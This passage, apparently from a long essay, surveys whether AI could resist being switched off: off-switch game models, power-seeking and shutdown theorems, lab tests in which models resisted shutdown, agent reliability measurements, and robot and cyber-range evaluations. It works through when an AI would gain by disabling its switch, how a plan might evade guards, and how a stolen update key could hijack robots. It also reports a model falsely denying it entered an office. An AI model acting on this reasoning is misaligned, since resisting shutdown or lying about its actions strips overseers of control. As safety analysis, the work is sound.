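If the assistant always waits for permission and can't tell the person which code it has, her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since the older code can at worst fail harmlessly. So even an assistant that shares the goal of a perfectly rational person may act without asking her half the time.

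If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would decide correctly in all four cases, and always deferring would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. That supports the reply about explanations, but only if the explanations are complete. In some of their constructed cases, one extra message turns an assistant that always waits into one that hardly ever does. In another, the best assistant asks the person less often once she learns her exact version number. Garber and colleagues don't know how common such cases are in practice. They also point out that a payoff may leave out some of what people care about, which could include whether anyone asked them.

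The philosopher Sven Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers cases where a person's answers don't reflect what they want. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. Because the gain is so small, Rob does better to book without asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. That threshold is easy to exceed, because people lie about their preferences, even to themselves.

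The expected loss to Alice is tiny if Rob's beliefs about her are reasonable, but Neth worries that they may not be. The Off-Switch Game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences exactly. If Rob may discount Alice's answers, designers instead have to specify his initial beliefs about her preferences well, which Neth thinks is probably just as hard.

Neth also questions whether a real machine would always value an answer. The proof requires a machine that maximizes expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. Exact revision is computationally intractable, so machines can at best approximate it. A machine designed to guard against the worst case may also sometimes avoid information because it could be misleading. These objections refute the guarantee of deference but don't establish how often a machine would fail to defer. Neth sees no good reason to think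 such failures would be extremely rare.

### Power-seeking theorems

The Off-Switch Game assumes that the robot's goal is to help. Another group of results covers all the goals a machine might have, not just that one.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) represents the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

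A small example shows why an agent would avoid shutdown under most possible goals. Suppose it must settle permanently in one of three states: a library, a garden or shutdown. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown in the other four. With 999 alternatives to shutdown, it would choose shutdown under only one assignment in a thousand.

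Turner and colleagues prove a general version, in which "most" means at least half of the ways to shuffle any given reward function's rewards among the states. If staying on gives the agent at least a copy of the options that shutdown gives, avoiding shutdown is at least as good a choice under most of these shuffled versions. They conclude that such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise the proportion from half to three-quarters in a toy example. They suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

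The 2019 theorems assume that the agent sees the whole state of a finite world and acts optimally, and trained systems do neither. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Krakovna and Kramar's extension of the theorems to goals that a system learns in training, but also repeats Turner's own warning that reward is not what trained systems optimize. The disconnection claim faces a further difficulty because Turner and colleagues treat a highly intelligent agent as one that acts optimally, which gives no way to compare a very good model with a slightly better one.

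The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most sustained criticism of these theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He objects that nobody picks a reward function by shuffling rewards among outcomes. Someone who meets an old lady might help, insult, mug or murder her, and most shuffles of the true moral values of these acts would favor something other than helping, but we can't infer from this what a decent person will do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

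Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favor going there. If a sophisticated agent would realize that Dreamland amounts to shutdown, then the number of states is little evidence of what the agent prefers. If it would not realize this, people could disable it by offering it Dreamland. This is a strong objection, because dividing shutdown into more states changes the theorem's conclusion without changing anything that matters to people.

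Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes finding power useful from seizing it at any cost. Money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank for it. This distinction matters a great deal to predictions that AI will disempower humanity, but less to the disconnection claim, because a machine could block its off switch without seeking power over anyone. Thorstad also reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and the model refused on moral grounds. The answer shows that the model understands the objection, but a reply in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would behave during a long task.

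### The shutdown problem

Thornley's *The shutdown problem* poses the design problem of building an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An inert object meets the second condition, but it is difficult to build an agent that meets all three.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out one of Thornley's theorems and its six assumptions. Among other things, the agent must have transitive preferences that don't depend on what else is on offer, prefer higher chances of better outcomes, and plan by reasoning backwards from the end. If such an agent can influence whether anyone presses the shutdown button, it will reliably prevent the press when it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably cause the press when it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

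An agent will leave its off switch alone only if it has no preference about being switched off, and that is hard to arrange in a competent agent. A warehouse agent that could pack 500 more boxes by staying on has a reason to stay on. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to remove such reasons by adjusting the agent's goal. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of that work was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

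Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, but do have preferences among outcomes in which they run equally long. The warehouse agent would then pack boxes well for as long as it ran, without trying to run longer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues that an agent's preferences should have gaps of this kind, and that the agent should be uncertain in the way the Off-Switch Game describes.

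The theorem would support the disconnection claim if more capable systems came closer to meeting its assumptions. That is plausible, since inconsistent preferences often lead to poor decisions, but the theorem doesn't show it.

### Can anyone decide in advance whether a program is safe?

A different argument concerns what people could know about a program before they run it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, start from Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. They then reason as follows:

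1. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program, on any input, will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and, if *T* halts, goes on to do something harmful.
3. The new program does harm exactly when *T* halts, so the checker would also reveal whether *T* halts.
4. No procedure can reveal that for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

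To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program and can take at least one harmful action. They define containment as stopping the machine when there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise, and they conclude that no strategy can do this in general.

The proof is sound, but a person can pull a plug without a checker. Cutting the power stops every harmful program, and it fails the definition of containment only because it stops harmless ones too. A timer that cuts the power after an hour will stop every program on that computer, including those whose behavior nobody could have predicted. The proof still matters for deciding when to use a switch, because it rules out an alarm that is right about every possible program.

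Alfonseca and colleagues' proof that no general method can determine whether a program is harmful doesn't rule out determining this for a particular program. They discuss "busy beavers", very simple programs that do as much as possible before halting. No general method can identify them, yet by 2024 researchers had proved that no halting program with five states runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. Engineers also verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics and poverty. People might reject the restrictions for that reason, but it doesn't make the machine impossible to switch off.

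The argument applies just as well to an unintelligent program that can run any other program, so it doesn't support the claim that more capable systems are harder to disconnect.

### Tests on language models

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found in laboratory tests that some leading language models resist shutdown when it would leave a task unfinished. Critics of the tests point out that a model may have been told both to finish its work and to allow the shutdown. If its instructions don't specify which takes priority, a model that keeps working may have misread them rather than tried to preserve itself. Defenders answer that some models resisted even when plainly instructed not to.

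A system that stops only when the order is perfectly worded is a problem for its operator whatever the cause, because people give hasty orders in emergencies. But the two explanations imply different effects of greater capability. If the models are confused, better models and clearer instructions should reduce the resistance. If they are treating the task as a fixed goal, like the robot that is certain of *U*, greater capability might not help and could make the resistance worse. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to give weaker and stronger models the same instructions, with the priority stated plainly, across many kinds of work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, which should make such comparisons easier.

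### The ability to disable the switch

The formal models address whether a machine has a motive to resist shutdown and assume that it has the ability. In the Off-Switch Game, the robot can bypass the human just by choosing to. Thornley's theorem applies only when the agent can prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) comes closer to the practical question by separating a system's decision to obey from whether the system and any subagents shut down, because a system might obey and still leave a subagent running.

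The worked example can show how the robot's choice depends on its ability to disable the switch. Suppose the human errs 30% of the time, so that deferring is worth 5.7 and acting is worth 7. A robot that can disable the switch at will should do so. Suppose instead that an attempt succeeds only with probability *d*, and that the human switches the robot off whenever it fails. Attempting is then worth 7*d*, which is more than deferring only if *d* is above about 0.81. If the switch defeats one attempt in five, the robot does better to leave it alone, even though its goal and its opinion of the human have not changed.

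Greater capability could raise *d*, but so could a careless operator or an unmonitored spare computer. The models don't give a value for *d*, so it has to be estimated from evidence about what AI systems can do in practice to avoid being stopped.

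## Measurements of reliability as AI agents grow more capable

In the off-switch calculation, the robot's choice depended on *d*, the chance that an attempt to disable the switch would succeed. Disabling a switch usually takes many steps, and so does obtaining an interface, so small failure rates matter. If the steps succeed or fail independently and a single failure ruins the plan, their chances of success multiply, as in pass^k. A plan of 100 steps then works about 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable.

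Checking and retrying weaken this effect. Suppose a system succeeds at each step 99% of the time, detects nine out of ten of its failures, and retries those steps once. Its success rate per step rises to about 99.9%, and the plan again works about 90% of the time, although the system is no better at any single attempt.

But some failures leave no chance to retry. If half of the system's failures set off an alarm that ends the plan, then even if it repairs all the others, it completes 100 steps only 61% of the time and 1,000 steps less than 1% of the time. A more capable system would have to reduce the failures that guards notice, not just the ones it can quietly repair.

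### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of AI on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent can act on its own.

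In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. In METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), the best public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

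The same proportional increase in task length can be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A longer horizon partly reflects greater reliability. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. METR also finds very similar trends in the horizon at 50% and 80% success. So as models improve, their success rate on tasks they used to complete half the time rises to 80%. New models still look unreliable on the longest tasks they can do, because the 50% horizon is by definition the task length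 at which they fail half the time.

### A constant failure rate

A plan with many parts needs far better than even odds on each part, so it matters how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive sample decays, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is the agent's half-life. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is

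S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/T₅₀),

so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon at any other success rate *p* is

T_p = T₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 80% horizon is 0.322 × 27 hours, or about 8.7 hours. The 99% horizon is 0.0145 × 27 hours, or about 23 minutes. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the horizon by about ten.

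In this model, all the horizons double together, so reliability on a task of fixed length rises with capability but takes a long time to become high. At METR's current rate, the 99% horizon would take about 22 months, or about six doublings, to grow from 23 minutes to 27 hours. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take another year.

### Whether the data fit the model

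Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. But with a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would always be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the measured ratio is lower. It was a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15 minutes against 59). For GPT-5 it was less than a fifth (25 minutes against 2 hours 17 minutes), according to METR's figures as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

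METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were even further apart, at about one hour and 14.5 hours. METR corrected a calculation mistake the next month. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the model a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates this noisy, for only three models, aren't enough to show that the gap is widening.

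Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the overall scale of the horizons and *k* sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The failure rate stays constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that *k* was below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Better models had a lower failure rate throughout a task, but *k* changed little.

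The choice of curve makes little difference near 50% and an enormous difference at high reliability. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the two models give:

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The bottom row extrapolates far beyond the measurements. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, yet Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

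### Bad luck or hard tasks

An agent's hourly failure rate can appear to fall with task length when measured across many tasks, even if it is constant within each one. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of failing in each hour of one kind of task and a 2% chance in each hour of another, and the two kinds are equally common. It completes 79% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks were alike, it would complete 0.79⁴, or 39%, of four-hour tasks. It actually completes 53%, because it still succeeds at most of the easier tasks.

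Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that horizon curves like those METR and Hamilton fitted cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeating a task helps separate bad luck from hard tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao also cites a reanalysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that an agent's ordinary horizon is about 2.4 times as long as the task length at which it has an even chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. It would be four times as long if all tasks were equally hard and the agent failed at a constant rate.

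A long plan could succeed far more often than the 50% horizon suggests if it contains only tasks that the agent always completes. But if it includes even one task that the agent never completes, the plan will fail no matter how often the agent retries.

A longer plan can also make a model less accurate on individual steps. In four experiments on two openly available models, Zhao gave the models the same opening steps in a short version of a task and in a version with twice as many steps. The models were less accurate on those opening steps in the longer version each time, and the largest part of the effect came from the longer lists they had to read. Multiplying together success rates measured on short tasks may therefore overstate an agent's chances of completing a long one.

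### Reliability across model generations

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures reliability separately from success. Its Princeton team included Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that capability does not necessarily lead to power. The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the team kept 26 of its tasks after discarding those with known errors.

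*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. It used twelve metrics covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers ran each task five times and tried five rewordings of the instructions. They also made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

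Newer models' stated confidence matched their actual success rates more closely, and the most capable models broke the fewest rules. But consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models still performed worse when someone merely reworded an instruction.

The disappointing result on consistency is partly due to how the team defined it. An agent that succeeds at a task in a fraction *q* of its runs scores (2*q* − 1)² for that task. An agent that fails all five runs therefore scores a perfect 1, while a more useful one that succeeds in three of the five scores 0.04. This is a reasonable measure of predictability, but it can hide progress in pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all *k* runs, which matters most for keeping an interface.

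*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) estimates pass^20, the chance that a model completes a task 20 times out of 20, for 507 business tasks, using 20 runs of each. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of single runs and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 58%, but average pass^20 rose from 12% to 47%. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-6 Astra and its runs had been independent, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on only about one task in 50,000. Its failures therefore come mostly from particular tasks that it handles badly.

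This is the clearest evidence that reliability can rise faster than capability, but the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, the highest share of any model tested, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times out of 20 was 18%.

Other repeated tests show wide gaps between succeeding once and succeeding every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores fell two- to threefold when the agents had to succeed in all three runs rather than just one. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them on every repeat. Cotra's post reports that, of 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

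### Changed conditions

Repeating an identical task doesn't show how an agent copes when its surroundings change. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models in 202,290 runs, comparing clean versions of tasks with versions with added hazards. The scores of the five best models on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. The five weakest lost 24.5 percentage points, about half as much. The weaker models weren't necessarily more robust, since a model that starts with a low score has fewer points to lose.

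Retrying helped little. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93% of the clean tasks on one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous ones even when the best of four attempts counted. All 13 models that ran four times lost more tasks by failing every attempt than by becoming inconsistent. Rankings also changed, with GPT-6 Astra rising from fifth on the clean tasks to first on the hazardous ones. A model's score under good conditions is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform in an unfamiliar building or network.

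### Real work and missing opponents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents perform on research inside the company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the OpenAI data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's real work. If the failure rate were constant, an agent that finishes 46% of three-hour tasks should have an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes, so the constant-rate model seems to overestimate reliability here as well. But if some of the tasks were impossible as set,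 an objection Naam discusses, even a very reliable agent would have a short 80% horizon.

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. METR's standard tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained, and have success criteria that a program can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but different time horizons. Physical tasks remain rare in all of this work.

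Judgment is another weak point. In a June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) found that the model solved some tasks no public model had solved, but occasionally misread subtle instructions. In its November tests, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

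The Princeton team deliberately left out adversarial attacks, which is the most important omission for the claim about access. It made its tools fail at random, so they were no more likely to fail after the agent made a mistake, whereas a guard who notices a mistake can revoke the agent's account.

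## Tests of AI at machines, laboratories and people

METR's tasks are nearly all software, so they give little idea of how well an AI would operate a pump or a robot arm, or direct a hired courier. Since 2025, researchers have tested models on most of the interfaces that matter to the access claim. In nearly all of these tests, the researchers connected the model to the equipment themselves, so the results show how well a model uses an interface but rarely whether it could have gained access to one on its own.

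### Industrial control

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, comes closest to testing whether a model can obtain an interface. It puts models into simulated computer networks and counts how often they complete every step. One simulation, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network and has 32 steps. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system, the kind that runs pumps and valves in a plant.

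By early May 2026, GPT-5.5 had completed the office network in two of ten attempts, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Only Claude Mythos Preview had completed it before, and no model had completed Cooling Tower. In the institute's update of 13 May, Claude Mythos completed Cooling Tower in about three of ten attempts and the office network in six, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

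The more capable models did clearly better on these tests. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed about half of the institute's isolated expert-level tasks in computer security and never completed the office network test. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview passed about 70% of the tasks and sometimes completed the network test. This is consistent with how the chances of success multiply across the steps of a long plan, so that greater reliability at each step raises the chance of finishing by a much larger factor.

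Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. A simulation also can't show what a plant's staff would do. If they can bypass the computers, as Ukraine's grid workers did in 2015, an AI that took over the control system might not keep control of the plant for long.

### Connecting to an unfamiliar robot

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a day in August 2025 when eight Anthropic employees, none of them a robotics expert, tried to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. They split into two equal teams, and only one could use Claude. On the tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its largest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot. The other team followed bad advice from the internet, had not connected by lunch, and needed a hint from the organizers. Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to the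 robot on its own.

Less than a year later, a second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 without human teammates. Claude took an average of under ten minutes over three trials to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed in the first phase. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, so the gain seems to have come from general capability.

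A researcher still plugged the laptop into the robot, typed the opening prompt and approved commands. Opus 4.7 therefore started with the physical connection that an AI on a distant server would have to arrange. It never fetched the ball, which people with a handheld controller managed after some practice. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards home, but controlled it poorly.

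The 2025 contest also included an unplanned test of a kill switch. Claude's users told their robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organizer standing next to the robot grabbed it and powered it off before it did any damage, which was easy with only one slow machine to stop.

### How much of the robot the model has to control

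A model can control a robot at several levels. It can set the force in each joint, write a program that does so, or send commands such as "walk forward" to a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that turns them into coordinated movements. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared these levels across several models and robot bodies, mostly in simulation.

How directly a model controlled the robot mattered about as much as which model it was. In kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, models that steered the robot's hand step by step succeeded 0% to 5.5% of the time. When the same models supervised a pretrained policy, even the older ones completed a meaningful share of the tasks. No model got a fallen humanoid robot back on its feet.

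On familiar tasks, the policy did better alone than under any model's supervision. Mythos Preview, generally the strongest model in the tests, reduced performance more than two older Claude models did because it overruled the policy too often. Capability was most useful on three new tasks that the policy could never complete alone, of which only Mythos Preview completed a significant share.

A model doesn't need to learn to control a robot's joints to gain access to the physical world. Pretrained walking policies are available for most commercial four-legged robots, so a model that obtained one of these robots would often be able to make it walk.

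Navigation is harder. Berman and colleagues also asked models to walk a real robot once around the corridors of an office, and all failed. In another real-world trial, Grok 4.1 Fast mistook the target table's reflection in a glass door for the table and steered the robot toward the door until somebody stopped it.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in shops and robots, had found similar weaknesses the year before. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used a small wheeled robot with built-in mapping, so the models had to supply only the judgement. The six tasks were parts of a butter delivery, such as finding the right package and waiting until the recipient had taken it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 40%, while three people who drove the robot through a web page averaged 95%. One task required detecting that the recipient was no longer at the location shown on the map,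 and no model did so in any run.

A version of Gemini trained for reasoning about the physical world succeeded in eight of 30 runs (27%), compared with twelve for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference is too small to show that the training did harm, but it is some evidence that the training didn't help much.

### The jump of autumn 2026

These results are already old. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and people soon connected it to cheap robot arms. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge that Astra made after five iterations, using an arm set up by an OpenAI robotics employee.

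A single painting shows what a model can do at its best, but results from repeated trials are more mixed. According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. The second task depends on delicate contact, where an error of a few millimetres matters.

Newer models improved quickly. Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, combines many benchmarks into one index in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On five of those benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% by November. Two general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now rank above every system built specifically for robots.

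The hardest tasks on real robots remain mostly unsolved. The leading language model fully completes one in ten, taking about 30 minutes and $115 in computing fees per completed task. According to Playground's projections, the completion rate would reach nine in ten within a year at the pace of progress since September, but only about one in four at the pace of the past two years. The faster projection extrapolates from only three months, so the slower one deserves as much attention.

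It is also unclear how much of the jump came from general capability. Across 21 language models, skill at coding predicts skill with robots well, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which on this index means about nine times the predicted odds of outscoring a rival. The coding scores of Google's Gemini 4 models rose more between versions than Astra's did, but their robot rating rose much less. Playground believes some laboratories have started to train their models for robots. If so, part of the improvement came from a choice that developers could have made differently.

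Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows how uneven the new skills are. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It practised each task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes and Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart or walking to a goal, but it succeeded in only 21 of the 60 scenes for the other six tasks. In the laundry task, no model got any items into the washing machine.

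A simulated contest in October produced a similar pattern, according to Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Four general models beat specialized robot systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialized system at handling objects, in tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

### Consistency and unfamiliar places

One success may be enough to demonstrate a robot, but an AI that depended on robots would need them to work every day. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports both single successes and reliability for drones. Andon Labs divided a simple job, finding and following a person in an office, into five parts and tested 15 models on simulated versions of them. The baseline was software that AI experts had written with the help of coding agents.

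Models met that standard on four of the five parts in at least one of ten runs. On average over the runs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met it on only three. It reached that consistency about six months after a model first exceeded the standard in a single run. With a real drone, Fable 5 followed a person more closely than the experts' software did, but it could not get from room to room because it mistook a wall for a doorway and flew into it.

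If the same six-month delay held elsewhere, poor consistency would protect people only for a short time. But the delay comes from an experiment in one office, with slow drones and a few people, in which nobody tried to get in a drone's way.

Robots in commercial use can be very reliable within a narrow job. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that warehouse robots pick or unload goods with over 99% reliability, and that one robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success. On a set of harder tasks, including turning a key in a lock, robots from the company Physical Intelligence succeeded about 52% of the time, and nobody showed that they could open a different lock.

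The main obstacle in early 2026 was transfer, meaning success with objects and places that were not in the training data. A Physical Intelligence robot could fold 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home, but Rivière and Denain found few other exceptions and advise against assuming transfer where nobody has tested it. The autumn's general models may have reduced this obstacle, since they start a task without specific training on it.

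To operate without people, an AI would need robots to do repair work, which Timothy Lee identified in 2023 as the weak point. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. But they can do little general repair work, even in highly controlled surroundings. Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Price might not stop an AI with plenty of money, but it limits how many robots people will buy and leave connected.

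AI models also make mistakes when controlling a robot that they rarely make in conversation. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text. When the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

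The researchers built the scenarios to provoke failures, so failure rates in ordinary use would be lower. The knife case was a failure to understand the surroundings, which better models may overcome. The false denials are more troubling, because an operator who relies on a robot's account of where it has been may not learn of a problem in time to use a kill switch.

### Robots that people have already bought

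An AI might not need to build or buy any robots. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) point out in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the research organization RAND, that millions of cars, drones and household machines already combine sensors, motors and a computer. They write that such machines could be "one software update or hack away" from carrying out somebody else's instructions. If many of them share a weakness, a criminal, a hostile government or a rogue AI could take control of them together.

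Vermeer and colleagues analyse a possibility and do not estimate how likely it is. Their strongest point is that ordinary customers would pay for the robots, charge them and let them into buildings. The remaining obstacle would be digital, where a capable AI has an advantage.

The number of robots an attacker could reach depends mainly on how the manufacturers distribute software. If a program stole one manufacturer's update key, it could change every robot that accepts updates signed with that key, even if the program was weak. A much more capable program could do far less if each robot accepted updates only through a cable. Capability would matter more afterwards, when the attacker had to get thousands of different machines to do something useful in places it had never seen.

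Vermeer and colleagues suggest allowing software updates only at authorized charging stations with a wired connection, and limiting a robot's speed, strength and functions to what its job requires. They also want robots to have an encrypted radio link that lets authorized people take control, and a way to be shut down safely from a distance. These ideas are in tension because an intruder who breaks the protection on a link for stopping a robot remotely could also use that link to get in.

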